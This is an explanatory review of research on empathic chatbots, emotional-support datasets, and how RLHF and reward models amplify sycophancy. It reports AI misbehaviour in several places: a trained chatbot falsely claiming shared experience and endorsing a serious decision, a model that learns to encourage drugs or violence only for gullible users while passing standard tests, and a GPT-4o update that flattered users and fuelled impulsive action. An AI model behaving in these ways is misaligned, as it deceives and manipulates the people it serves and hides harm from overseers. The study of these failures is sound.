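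In *Patients' and Clinicians' Perceptions of Clinician-Expressed Empathy in Advanced Cancer Consultations*, doctors' ratings of their own empathy correlated only weakly (0.12) with their patients' ratings. The patients' ratings were associated with their anxiety after the consultation and with their satisfaction, but the doctors' ratings were associated with neither. As in the GP consultations, though, good news could have affected how patients rated empathy, anxiety and satisfaction.

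### Helplines and written feedback

Few studies link the wording of text-based counselling to how people fare later. The closest helpline study, *Machine Learning Approach to Identifying Empathy*, examined telephone calls. Callers tended to be less distressed at the end of a call when the counsellor was rated more empathetic. The correlations were −0.41 and −0.44 on two empathy scales, and a weaker, statistically unreliable −0.23 on a third.

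Callers' distress at the start was unrelated to the empathy ratings, so counsellors did not seem more empathic just because their callers started out calm. But a caller who calms down partway through may make the counsellor sound more empathic. The study also measured distress only up to the end of the call, and text messages have no equivalent of a soothing voice.

The best evidence on written support is a Swedish trial, *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 263 adults to a nine-week online programme with written feedback, the same programme without feedback, or a waiting list. A human therapist or an AI wrote the feedback about once a week. A psychologist checked every AI message before sending it and changed none. The researchers told half of each feedback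 group the truth about the source and misled the other half.

Before treatment, 74% of people thought the programme would be more credible with human feedback, but neither the real nor the stated source of the feedback had a detectable effect on social anxiety. On a scale from 0 to 68, people with AI feedback ended 1.15 points worse than those with human feedback, with a confidence interval from 3.62 points better to 5.91 points worse.

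The interval is too wide to establish that AI feedback is as good as human feedback, and only 96 of the 176 people who received feedback supplied final scores. People who received no feedback improved about as much, so most of the benefit may have come from the exercises rather than the written feedback, whoever wrote it.

Participants also rated their alliance with the feedback writer every week. Those who reported a stronger alliance had less anxiety in the next phase of treatment, while lower anxiety did not predict a stronger alliance later. This pattern is consistent with a good relationship helping people recover. But the effect was tiny (a standardized coefficient of −0.07), and Hlynsson and colleagues acknowledge that it would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests they ran.

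### A friendlier chatbot for a month

The strongest test of likeability comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, and the University of Oxford. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made the language model Llama 3.1 friendlier or colder by degrees. They found a pattern in its internal activity that corresponds to "relationship-seeking" (joking, simulating emotion, claiming personal experiences and showing interest in the user). Adding this pattern while the model wrote increased these behaviours, and subtracting it made the model formal and distant.

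The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of five versions, from very cold to very friendly. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table compares the friendly versions with the cold ones:

| Measure | Friendly minus cold |
|---|---|
| Engaging (0–100) | +7.4 |
| Likeable (0–100) | +5.4 |
| Helpful (0–100) | +0.2 (not reliable) |
| Felt understood and connected (0–100) | +10.3 |
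| Wants AI companionship in future (0–100) | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after a month (standard deviations) | 0.00 |
| Social health after a month (standard deviations) | +0.04 (not reliable) |

Emotional health combines depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, and social health combines loneliness and contact with others. Higher ratings did not come with better outcomes. The confidence interval for the friendlier style's effect on emotional health runs from −0.05 to 0.05, so the trial was large enough to rule out all but a very small average benefit.

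In the first conversation, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the friendly versions had fallen a little and ratings of the cold ones had risen. Ratings from the first conversation alone would therefore have overstated how much people went on liking the friendly versions.

Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned the conversation topic. People who discussed emotional matters enjoyed the early conversations more than those who debated UK policy, but had slightly worse emotional health after a month (−0.06 standard deviations). The researchers suspect that the emotional conversations failed to help rather than did harm. The policy debaters ended up in better emotional health than people in a separate study who had only one conversation with the AI and returned a month later, while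 those who discussed their feelings ended up about the same as the people in that study. This comparison is weaker than the others because the researchers didn't randomly assign people between the two studies.

The trial compared friendly chatbots with cold ones, so it can't show whether either is better than no chatbot. Relationship-seeking is also broader than emotional support, since it includes behavior such as a chatbot claiming to have had a bad day at work, which is different from saying "that sounds hard".

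### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. For 28 days, 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

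An automatic classifier found empathy in 47% of ChatGPT's text messages, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one. After adjusting for time spent, people in the text group were slightly lonelier after four weeks and more emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people in either voice group. The advantage of voice shrank among heavy users. More empathic wording did not come with better outcomes, though text and speech differ in too many other ways to conclude that the wording caused the worse ones.

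Some favourable views of the chatbot were associated with better outcomes and others with worse ones. People who believed it recognised and cared about their troubles were socialising slightly more with other people by the end. Those who saw it as a friend were socialising less, and those who trusted it more were more dependent on it. A single score for how much people liked the chatbot would hide these differences. The researchers asked about these perceptions only at the end, so they can't tell whether the perceptions or the outcomes came first.

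People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier, but they chose how long to spend, so loneliness may have led them to use it more. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the small average fall in loneliness over the month might have happened without one.

### Following the advice

Outcomes can also depend on what people do after a conversation. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 UK adults to talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes about either a personal issue (health, careers or relationships) or their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 76% of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 60% of the hobby group.

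Both groups thought the advice had made them feel better to about the same degree. Immediately after the conversation, the people who had discussed a personal issue reported lower wellbeing than the hobby group, perhaps because they had just spent 20 minutes thinking about a problem. At the follow-up, the groups did not reliably differ, so discussing a personal issue showed no lasting benefit over discussing a hobby.

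Within each group, though, higher ratings did go with better outcomes. People who followed the advice rated it about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who did not, and their wellbeing improved more. This was equally true of people who followed tips about a hobby. Readiness to make changes, which could lead people both to follow advice and to feel better, is a more likely explanation than the advice itself. Without the hobby group, researchers might have concluded that GPT-4o's advice on relationships works.

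In an exploratory analysis by Luettgau and colleagues, people were more likely to follow the advice when the chatbot had flattered them. The researchers did not vary flattery deliberately, so the people who received more of it may have differed in other ways.

### Company for lonely students

*Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (UBC, 2026) describes a trial at the University of British Columbia with 296 first-semester students. Every day for two weeks, the students texted another new student, chatted with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or wrote one sentence in a journal. Sam was instructed to listen, validate feelings and check in.

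Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, and students were in a less negative mood after chatting with it than after journaling. But only the students who texted another person became less lonely. The researchers suspect that people also need to give support, which the students did far more with each other than with Sam.

Students' behaviour afterwards was a better guide to whether they benefited than the chatbot's empathy was. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that students with a human partner were the most likely to keep up the routine, and that a third of them swapped contact details. Very few students kept chatting with Sam, the chatbot. The human pairs had an advantage because they had met briefly in person first. Most of the students were also not very lonely, so the result may not apply to someone who has nobody to text.

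### Chatbots built as treatment

Trials of chatbots designed to treat or coach people give more encouraging results. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, describes the best-known one. The trial assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to a chatbot called Therabot or to a waiting list. *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (Psychiatric News, 2025) reports that the Therabot group's symptoms improved more than the waiting-list group's. *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (Dartmouth, 2025) reports that users trusted Therabot about as much as people trust a mental health professional.

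In this trial, the group as a whole gave Therabot good ratings and had good outcomes, but this doesn't show that the people who trusted Therabot most improved most.

Two trials also found benefits. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested a single session with a chatbot that helps people reframe their beliefs about a relationship that has ended. At the main measurement a week later, people who had the session reported less distress than those who only filled in questionnaires. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested Flourish, a wellbeing app with a chatbot that recommends coping strategies, on US college students. Over six weeks, loneliness fell faster among students with the app than in the control group.

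Exercises and reframing may help where friendliness alone does not, but the treatment trials also had an easier comparison. People on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, whereas Kirk and colleagues and Luettgau and colleagues compared one AI conversation with another. People with depression or a recent break-up also have more room to improve than a cross-section of British adults. A fairer test of Therabot would compare it with an equally warm chatbot that offers no treatment.

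### Comfort as a help and as a substitute

There is a good case for caring whether people feel understood, even if it changes nothing else. Relief from a bad mood is worth having, and the Vancouver students and the people who talked to friendlier versions of Llama felt somewhat better after their chats. Feeling understood may also keep someone in treatment long enough for its harder parts to work. A fatigued patient who finds a chatbot cold will probably stop using it before it can suggest a five-minute walk. The therapy correlations and the Swedish alliance result are consistent with this view but don't establish it.

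The opposing worry is that people will seek comfort instead of making changes. The person whose sister missed the birthday dinner could talk to a chatbot every evening, feel calmer each time and never ring her. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on sycophancy, a single approving conversation left people less willing to repair a conflict. But the researchers measured intentions and did not follow people to see whether they made up.

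The month-long trials show that people can become attached to a chatbot without gaining from it. Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of their participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. They estimate that this happens to one more person for every 23 given a friendly version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the conversations are also about emotional matters.

Talking to a chatbot may also change where people look for support next time. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, a five-minute conversation with an AI made people more willing to choose one again, including people who had asked for a human. The same team analysed a 28-day study with OpenAI, apparently the ChatGPT trial described above, and found that daily conversations shifted people's preferences from humans towards AI, but only when the topics were personal. In Fang and colleagues' analysis, people assigned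 personal topics also ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but less dependent on the chatbot, which doesn't fit the simple explanation that AI replaces friends.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that AI use displaces human company. The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to stop using AI for two weeks, while 319 carried on. Loneliness fell more among those who stopped (a coefficient of −0.099), and they interacted more with other people. The effect was small, and participants knew which group they were in. Those who stopped also gave up AI for everything, so someone who asked a colleague instead of ChatGPT for help with a spreadsheet would count as having more human contact, even if they had never told a chatbot about their feelings.

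## How do crowdworkers' judgments enter the datasets used for training?

Crowdworkers wrote the two best-known public datasets of supportive conversations. For one dataset, they also labelled the replies and gave most of the scores used to decide which conversations to keep. Researchers have trained many systems on these datasets, but companies publish little about the data they use to train their commercial assistants.

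### Short stories and short answers

Rashkin, Smith and colleagues (2018) introduced the older dataset, EmpatheticDialogues, in *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models*. They hired 810 US workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for short online tasks. Each worker chose an emotion word, such as "proud" or "afraid", and wrote one to three sentences about a time they had felt that way. Workers then chatted in pairs, taking turns to tell their story and to listen. The listener saw neither the emotion word nor the written description.

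This produced 24,850 conversations spread fairly evenly across 32 emotions. The conversations averaged 4.3 messages of about 15 words, so a listener typically wrote only two short replies. The researchers asked listeners to be empathetic but do not describe training them. For quality control, they checked random samples from the most active workers. The median worker took part in 8 conversations and the average worker in 61, so a minority of workers wrote much of the dataset.

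*Estimating Subjective Crowd-Evaluations as an Additional Objective to Improve Natural Language Generation* (2021) points out that nobody rated the finished conversations. The emotion word describes the speaker's story, not the quality of the reply. In one conversation, the speaker says they are at their best when eating their favourite meal, and the listener answers "nice" and then "really?". A model trained on the dataset learns from those replies as much as from thoughtful ones.

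Crowdworkers also judged the models that Rashkin and colleagues trained. Training on the dataset raised one model's empathy rating from 2.31 to 3.25 out of 5, while human replies scored 4.19. When a user mentioned that someone had come to their door with a gun, the model without this training replied that they might be joking. The trained model's reply, "Oh no! What did you do?", was warmer but didn't include a question about whether the person was safe.

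### Training amateurs to give support

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems*, prepared their crowdworkers much more carefully for a second dataset, ESConv. They adapted the psychologist Clara Hill's three stages of helping: exploring the problem, gaining insight into it, and acting on it. They replaced insight with comforting, because reinterpreting someone's feelings and behaviour is difficult and risky for an inexperienced supporter. They also left out "challenging", or pointing out contradictions or irrational beliefs that the person hasn't noticed or doesn't want to change.

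This was a sensible precaution with amateurs, but before anyone had written a message, it ruled out skills that a CBT therapist relies on and much of what Chi and colleagues call reframing.

Applicants for the supporter role took eleven short lessons, each with an example and a quiz question, and 425 of 5,449 passed. Liu and colleagues describe the pay only as "a reasonable hourly wage".

Supporters had to choose a strategy from a list before writing each message, and their choice became its label:

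| Label | What the supporter does | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Asks about the problem | 20.9% |
| Others | Exchanges pleasantries, or anything not listed here | 18.1% |
| Affirmation and reassurance | Praises the person's strengths or encourages them | 16.1% |
| Providing suggestions | Proposes a change without telling them what to do | 15.6% |
| Self-disclosure | Shares a similar experience or feeling | 9.4% |
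| Reflection of feelings | Describes the person's feelings | 7.8% |
| Information | Offers facts, opinions or resources | 6.1% |
| Restatement or paraphrasing | Rephrases what the person said more concisely | 5.9% |

No label covers disagreeing with someone or checking whether they are in danger. A supporter could still do either, but would have to choose another label.

### One conversation from start to finish

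In Liu and colleagues' example, the support-seeker is a student whose school has closed because of the pandemic. Before the chat, the student fills in a survey, choosing "academic pressure" from five types of problem and "anxiety" from seven emotions, and rating the anxiety's intensity as 5 out of 5.

The supporter begins by asking why the student is frustrated, and labels this a question. After hearing about the closure, the supporter calls it upsetting and praises the student for coping (affirmation), then adds that they would have been frustrated too (self-disclosure). The platform then asks the student to rate how helpful those two messages were, from one to five stars, and repeats this after every two messages from the supporter.

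The student mentions worrying about final exams. The supporter replies that they can see how that would be frustrating and labels the reply "restatement", although it fits the definition of reflecting feelings at least as well. The supporter then suggests talking to parents or a close friend. By the end, the student feels better, promises to take some action that week, and rates the intensity as 2. The student also scores the supporter's empathy and relevance.

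A drop from 5 to 2 is information from the support-seeker, which most studies in this field lack. But it measures relief at the end of a chat, when the student has just thanked a stranger for their time, and nobody checked whether the student talked to anyone that week.

### Which conversations survived

Liu and colleagues collected 2,472 conversations and discarded those that were unfinished or had fewer than 16 messages, which left 1,342. An automatic filter then kept 1,053. To pass, a conversation had to meet at least three of four conditions:

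- The seeker's distress fell by at least one point.
- The seeker rated the supporter's empathy at least 3 out of 5.
- The seeker rated the supporter's relevance at least 4 out of 5.
- The supporter's messages averaged at least eight words.

The seeker's messages also had to average at least six words. Three of the four main conditions were based on the seeker's ratings, so a conversation needed at least two favourable ratings to pass. If the seeker skipped the final survey, the filter used their last star ratings instead.

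The researchers tuned these thresholds on 100 conversations to match the judgments of three annotators, who had received the same training as the supporters. The final rule matched their judgments moderately well (average kappa of 0.576). A slightly stricter rule matched them a little better, but the researchers rejected it because it would have removed many more conversations.

Average distress in the final dataset fell from 4.04 to 2.14, which Liu and colleagues take as evidence that the support worked. But the filter favoured conversations in which distress fell, so some of the drop comes from selection. A conversation in which the supporter asked a useful but uncomfortable question, and left the seeker thoughtful rather than relieved, would have been less likely to be kept.

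### Errors in the labels

Newly trained supporters reviewed the strategy labels that crowdworkers had given to 2,545 messages in their conversations. The researchers checked each label that more than three-quarters of reviewers disagreed with, and changed 139, or about 5% of all the labels reviewed. This threshold would have caught clear mistakes but not borderline ones, such as the student's "restatement".

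A larger problem was that distress scores had apparently not fallen in 130 conversations that met the other conditions. Liu and colleagues concluded that most of these seekers had read the scale backwards, and changed the score in 92% of cases. Their explanation is plausible because the same seekers had given good ratings elsewhere. The researchers used those ratings to guide their corrections, which affect roughly one in nine conversations in the final dataset.

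Later work found that one label per reply is often too few. In *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations*, Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2026) examined the public release of ESConv, which has 1,300 conversations. Supporters used two or more strategies in 17.7% of their turns, but most systems trained on the dataset assume only one per turn.

More detailed instructions might not have helped much, because Kumar and colleagues cite evidence that crowdworkers doing short labelling tasks tend not to read complicated guidelines. ESConv's requirement that workers pass a quiz before starting is a reasonable way to address that problem.

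### From labels to rewards

Zhu and colleagues used the crowdworkers' labels to train Llama 3.1. In one version, the model earned a reward according to how closely its sequence of strategies matched the crowdworker's:

$$\text{reward} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of edits needed}}{\text{length of the longer sequence}}$$

If the crowdworker only asked a question, a model that offers reassurance and then asks a question receives a reward of 0.5, because removing the reassurance takes one edit in a sequence of two. A model that only makes a suggestion receives 0, even if the suggestion is excellent.

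GPT-5 scores very low by this standard. It matched the crowdworker's exact strategies in 0.67% of replies, compared with 33.5% for the best version of the much smaller Llama model. GPT-5's replies also differed far more in length from the crowdworkers' than Llama's did. These results show that GPT-5 supports people differently from ESConv's crowdworkers, but not whether its support is better or worse.

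Training on ESConv can also teach habits that a clinician would question. Liu and colleagues trained the chatbot BlenderBot on it, and in 100 comparisons people preferred the trained version's support to the original's by 73 to 20. In a conversation included in the paper to illustrate the improvement, someone whose friend drinks all day wonders about cutting off contact for a while. The trained version calls this "a great idea", says it would do the same, and labels the reply affirmation. It later falsely claims to have been in the same situation. The original was worse, since it mostly talked about itself, but the trained version endorsed a serious decision after a few messages.

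*Dialogue Systems for Emotional Support via Value Reinforcement* (2025) describes a second use of the ESConv seekers' scores, as the basis for an automatic judge built with GPT-4o mini. Its developers checked their GPT-based scoring against licensed therapists, whereas ESConv's own filter had no such check.

### Upvotes and thanks

Forums offer a cheaper source of judgments because readers have already voted. Alghamdi, Kumarage and colleagues (2025), in *RedditESS*, labelled 8,503 Reddit comments as effective or ineffective support by combining three signals:

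| Signal | What counts as effective | Comments that passed |
|---|---|---|
| The poster's later edits or follow-ups | Thanks for the support received, credited to every comment under the post | 60% |
| Votes | At least one upvote from someone else, and no sign of controversy | 84% |
| The poster's direct reply | Thanks, in an overwhelmingly positive tone | 46% |

A majority vote of the three crowdworkers decided each comment's label, except that comments other users received poorly were automatically labeled ineffective. About two-thirds of comments were labeled effective.

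Three subject-matter experts then reviewed 564 comments. They agreed with 94.68% of the "effective" labels but only 27.30% of the "ineffective" ones, which Alghamdi and colleagues attribute to a deliberately strict standard. A strict standard is reasonable for collecting good examples, but it left many comments that experts considered supportive labeled "ineffective". The researchers used the effective comments as preference data. Using the ineffective ones as examples of what to avoid would teach a model to avoid a lot of decent support.

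The signals also favour comments that please people immediately. A question like "Have you told your doctor about the new dose?" may be the most useful comment under a post but get a one-word answer and no thanks. Sharma and colleagues found that replies on TalkLife that explored the person's situation got fewer likes but more answers.

### Dialogues written by language models

Crowdworkers are slow and real counselling transcripts are private, so researchers increasingly have language models write the conversations. *AugESC* (2022), an early example, describes how a language model completed partial dialogues to extend ESConv to more topics. A newer dataset, ServeForEmo, contains 3,700 conversations between language models playing a seeker, a counsellor and a supporter, according to *An Offline Mobile Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support* (2025).

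Synthetic datasets can inherit the crowdworkers' choices. *SocialSim* (2025) reports that its generated conversations used a mix of strategies similar to ESConv's and scored higher in human quality ratings. *ES-MemEval* (2026) attributes gaps in the topics its synthetic dataset covers to the skewed mix of topics in ESConv, whose seekers could choose from only five types of problem.

Other synthetic datasets follow their prompts instead. Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Destination, Wrong Journey*, compared ESConv with eight of them, using a language model to label the conversations. The table shows how often supporters used four strategies, as a share of their turns:

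| Dataset | Questions | Affirmation | Suggestions | Self-disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESConv (crowdworkers) | 23.8% | 20.0% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| CACTUS (GPT-4o, from therapy plans) | 26.2% | 25.2% | 32.5% | 0.0% |
| SimPsyDial (GPT-4, from real posts) | 17.6% | 17.1% | 49.0% | 0.1% |
| PsychEval (GPT-5, from clinical cases) | 47.4% | 2.0% | 46.6% | 0.1% |
| Gong and colleagues' two-agent dialogues | 4.7% | 47.5% | 38.2% | 0.0% |

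The last row came from a prompt that emphasised validation, and nearly half the resulting turns were affirmation. Researchers call this overuse of a few strategies "preference bias". *Mitigating Strategy Preference Bias in Emotional Support Conversation via Uncertainty Estimations* (2025) proposes rewarding a model partly for choosing the correct strategy, so someone again has to decide beforehand which strategy is correct.

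The synthetic supporters were also less responsive. In ESConv, the emotional tone of a supporter's message helped predict how the seeker would feel next, even after accounting for how the seeker already felt and how far the conversation had gone. This link was small, and it was even weaker in all eight synthetic datasets. Detailed prompts, including those given to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, made the overall course of recovery more lifelike but did not fix this. A model trained on such dialogues could learn that people tend to feel better around the middle of a conversation, but not what helps them feel better.

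Gong and colleagues measure realism mainly by closeness to ESConv, so crowdworkers set the standard here too. Their study also includes AnnoMI, a set of professionally performed demonstrations of motivational interviewing, which helps people find their own reasons to change a habit. Only 27.7% of the AnnoMI conversations ended on a positive emotion, compared with 67.3% in ESConv. The comparison is rough because fewer AnnoMI conversations began with distress, but evidently not every professional conversation aims for a cheerful ending.

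### Missing clinicians

Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) report in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* that most public mental health datasets consist of synthetic dialogue, crowdworkers' role-play or social media posts, often without expert labels. They cite a review in which only 5% of studies used data from real care. One of the sources they used began as 260 counselling sessions, but ChatGPT reworked these into 8,187 entries, so the wording is partly a chatbot's even if the advice is a therapist's.

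Some datasets add experienced reviewers at the end. For *EmplifAI* (2026), a Japanese dataset of medical conversations, crowdworkers wrote the replies and two research assistants with medical annotation experience screened them for "empathetic toxicity". They objected to a reply telling an angry patient to punch the doctor, but also to a milder one agreeing that all doctors are like that. The second is the kind of endorsement that lay raters often miss. (A later section covers datasets in which therapists supply the preferences themselves.)

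### Research systems and commercial assistants

These datasets have influenced later research. ESConv had 330 citations by June 2025, according to *Before and After ChatGPT* (2026), and new systems such as *PRCCF* (2026) still use it for training and testing. *Empathy Level Alignment via Reinforcement Learning for Empathetic Response Generation* (2024) uses EmpatheticDialogues for the same purposes.

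The influence of these datasets on commercial assistants is mostly unknown. Several of Zhu's co-authors work at Alibaba Cloud, but their paper describes an experiment and doesn't show that Alibaba's products are trained on ESConv. Both datasets are public, so a company could have included them in the text it collects, but 1,300 conversations would be a tiny share of it. OpenAI has said that clinicians wrote and rated replies for its 2025 update to GPT-5.

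The behaviour of commercial models gives a little evidence against a strong influence from ESConv's crowdworkers. ESConv's supporters asked questions in about a fifth of their messages and often talked about themselves. In the first study by Gueorguieva and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo rarely asked questions and never talked about itself. The single-reply format explains some of that difference, but if GPT-4 Turbo learned its manner from crowdworkers, it probably learned it from others than ESConv's.

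## What does a reward model learn from raters like these?

A reward model learns to give high scores to the kinds of reply that raters choose. If raters often overlook endorsement, the model learns to penalize it only weakly, and a preference for longer or warmer replies can outweigh that penalty. Experiments confirm that training on people's approval can make a language model agree too readily. Companies publish too little to show how much raters' oversights have shaped the assistants people use.

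### From choices to scores

Developers usually assume that each reply has a score, written $r$, and that raters are more likely to choose the higher-scoring of two replies when the gap is larger. In the standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give each reply a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 point gives the higher-scoring reply a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Developers adjust the reward model until its scores predict the raters' recorded choices as well as possible. The records include which reply won but not why, so a reply chosen for its length looks the same as one chosen for its wisdom.

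Suppose raters compare replies to the person whose sister missed the birthday dinner. The 60% detection rate in this example comes from Chi and colleagues' test of whether lay raters can spot endorsement. All the other numbers are invented.

When two replies have the same content, raters choose the longer one 70% of the time. By the formula, the extra length is worth ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3) = 0.85 points. When two replies are equally long and only one agrees that the sister doesn't care, raters who notice the agreement choose the other reply 80% of the time. Raters who miss it choose the other reply only 40% of the time, because agreement sounds a little more supportive. If 60% of raters notice, the reply that doesn't agree wins 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 40% = 64% of the time.

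| | All raters notice | 60% notice |
|---|---|---|
| Non-endorsing reply wins, at equal length | 80% | 64% |
| Penalty for endorsement | 1.39 | 0.58 |
| Bonus for length | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Longer, endorsing reply wins against a shorter, non-endorsing one | 37% | 57% |

With 60% detection, the longer reply wins even though most raters can see its fault and dislike it. The balance tips at 75% detection.

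The 60% detection rate is probably too high for ordinary preference data, because it comes from majority votes by people told to look for endorsement. If 40% of raters noticed the endorsement, the longer, endorsing reply would win 65% of the time. But the result depends just as much on the invented numbers. If length alone won 60% of comparisons instead of 70%, that reply would win 46% of the time at the original detection rate.

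### Training towards the score

Next, the assistant writes several replies to a message, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty usually keeps the assistant from drifting too far from its starting point. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this step mathematically. In the ideal case, training multiplies the starting probability of each reply by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. The number $\beta$ measures how hard training pushes towards high scores. If the assistant starts out writing the two replies from the example equally often, this is how often it would write the longer, endorsing one afterwards:

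| Strength of training ($\beta$) | All raters notice | 60% notice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 37% | 57% |
| 5 | 6% | 80% |
| 10 | Under 1% | 94% |

A slight preference among raters can therefore become an almost constant habit in the assistant.

Shapira and colleagues tested this prediction on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored all the replies with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring reply from ever larger batches made agreement more common on those questions and rarer on the rest.

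The reward models thus scored true answers above false ones more often than not. However, raters could know or look up the answers to these questions, but someone rating a reply to the birthday message can't look up whether the sister cares.

The same analysis shows that a few strong rejections can outweigh many mild preferences when scores are averaged. Lay raters distrust obvious flattery, so they might reject gushing replies firmly enough that endorsement scores badly on average, even though a calm sentence about the sister's motives still scores well. Training would then remove the gushing and leave the calm endorsement. This is an inference from the theory, and Shapira and colleagues did not test it.

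### What early reward models picked up

Length was one of the first biases that researchers measured. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained Llama models on three sets of preference data. On general questions, where people rated the replies, the average reply grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words), and only 2% of the gain in reward came from anything other than length. On technical questions, where the preferences came from readers' upvotes, 53% of the gain came from something other than length.

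The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length. On the general questions, simulated raters preferred the resulting replies to the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% when the real reward model was used. The preferred reply in the training data was only slightly more likely to be the longer one, so the reward models had exaggerated a mild preference for longer replies. None of this data was specifically about emotional support, where a longer reply may add comfort as well as padding.

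For *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), researchers had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of replies from a public Anthropic dataset for 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and checked which features predicted the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, although no feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful replies.

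The researchers also tested the reward model used to train Claude 2, Anthropic's assistant, on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that included an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time. The test was demanding because each agreeing reply was the most persuasive of 4,096 attempts. Crowdworkers who were not allowed to look anything up also chose the truthful reply less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

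Picking the reply this reward model scored highest, out of up to 32, made the assistant less likely to repeat a user's mistake, but the full training process made it more likely to do so. Some sycophancy was already present before this stage of training, so the raters cannot have been its only source.

Later reward models had similar preferences. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote replies so that the two versions differed mainly in one feature. Reward models favoured the padded version in 60.1% of pairs. Human raters and reward models both chose flattering versions about half the time, but LLM judges chose them 75% to 85% of the time. The flattery was blatant ("your insightful question", for example), so the result is only weak evidence about calm endorsement. It does suggest that replacing human raters with an LLM can add a bias that the humans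 didn't have.

Developers can also train on ratings from users themselves. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one set of conversations, the model played a therapist to users tempted by things like drugs or violence. When every user rewarded encouragement to act on these temptations, the model learned to give it.

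When only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users and behave properly with everyone else. It could recognise them because the researchers had written hints of gullibility or dependence into their backgrounds. Standard tests for sycophancy often showed little change. The experiment shows that a model can look fine on average while harming a small group, but not how many real users would reward such encouragement.

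### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the clearest case in a commercial product. On 25 April 2025, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

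Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some experienced model designers who tested it for the company thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because the users had liked it. It later called this the wrong decision.

This is good evidence that users' approval can mislead a developer, but weaker evidence about what caused the sycophancy, because the update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. In its first statement about the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company acknowledged that trying to be supportive can have unintended side effects.

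ChatGPT users were also rating replies to their own messages, while most of the lay raters in this report judged replies to strangers. Shapira and colleagues predict that reward models will be more sycophantic when people rate answers to their own prompts, because someone with a mistaken belief is likely to prefer an answer that agrees with it. They have not tested this. If they are right, paid observers would be a safer source of ratings than users, even if they fail to notice much of the endorsement in replies.

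### Does warmth bring agreement with it?

If warmth and agreeableness tend to go together in a model's writing, raters who reward only warmth might still end up with a more agreeable assistant. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether the two go together in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies to sound warmer while keeping the same meaning, then trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies.

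The warm models gave more wrong answers to factual and medical questions than the original models did. The gap averaged 7.4 percentage points on plain questions and 11.9 when the user mentioned feeling sad. When the user stated a false belief, the gap was 11 points.

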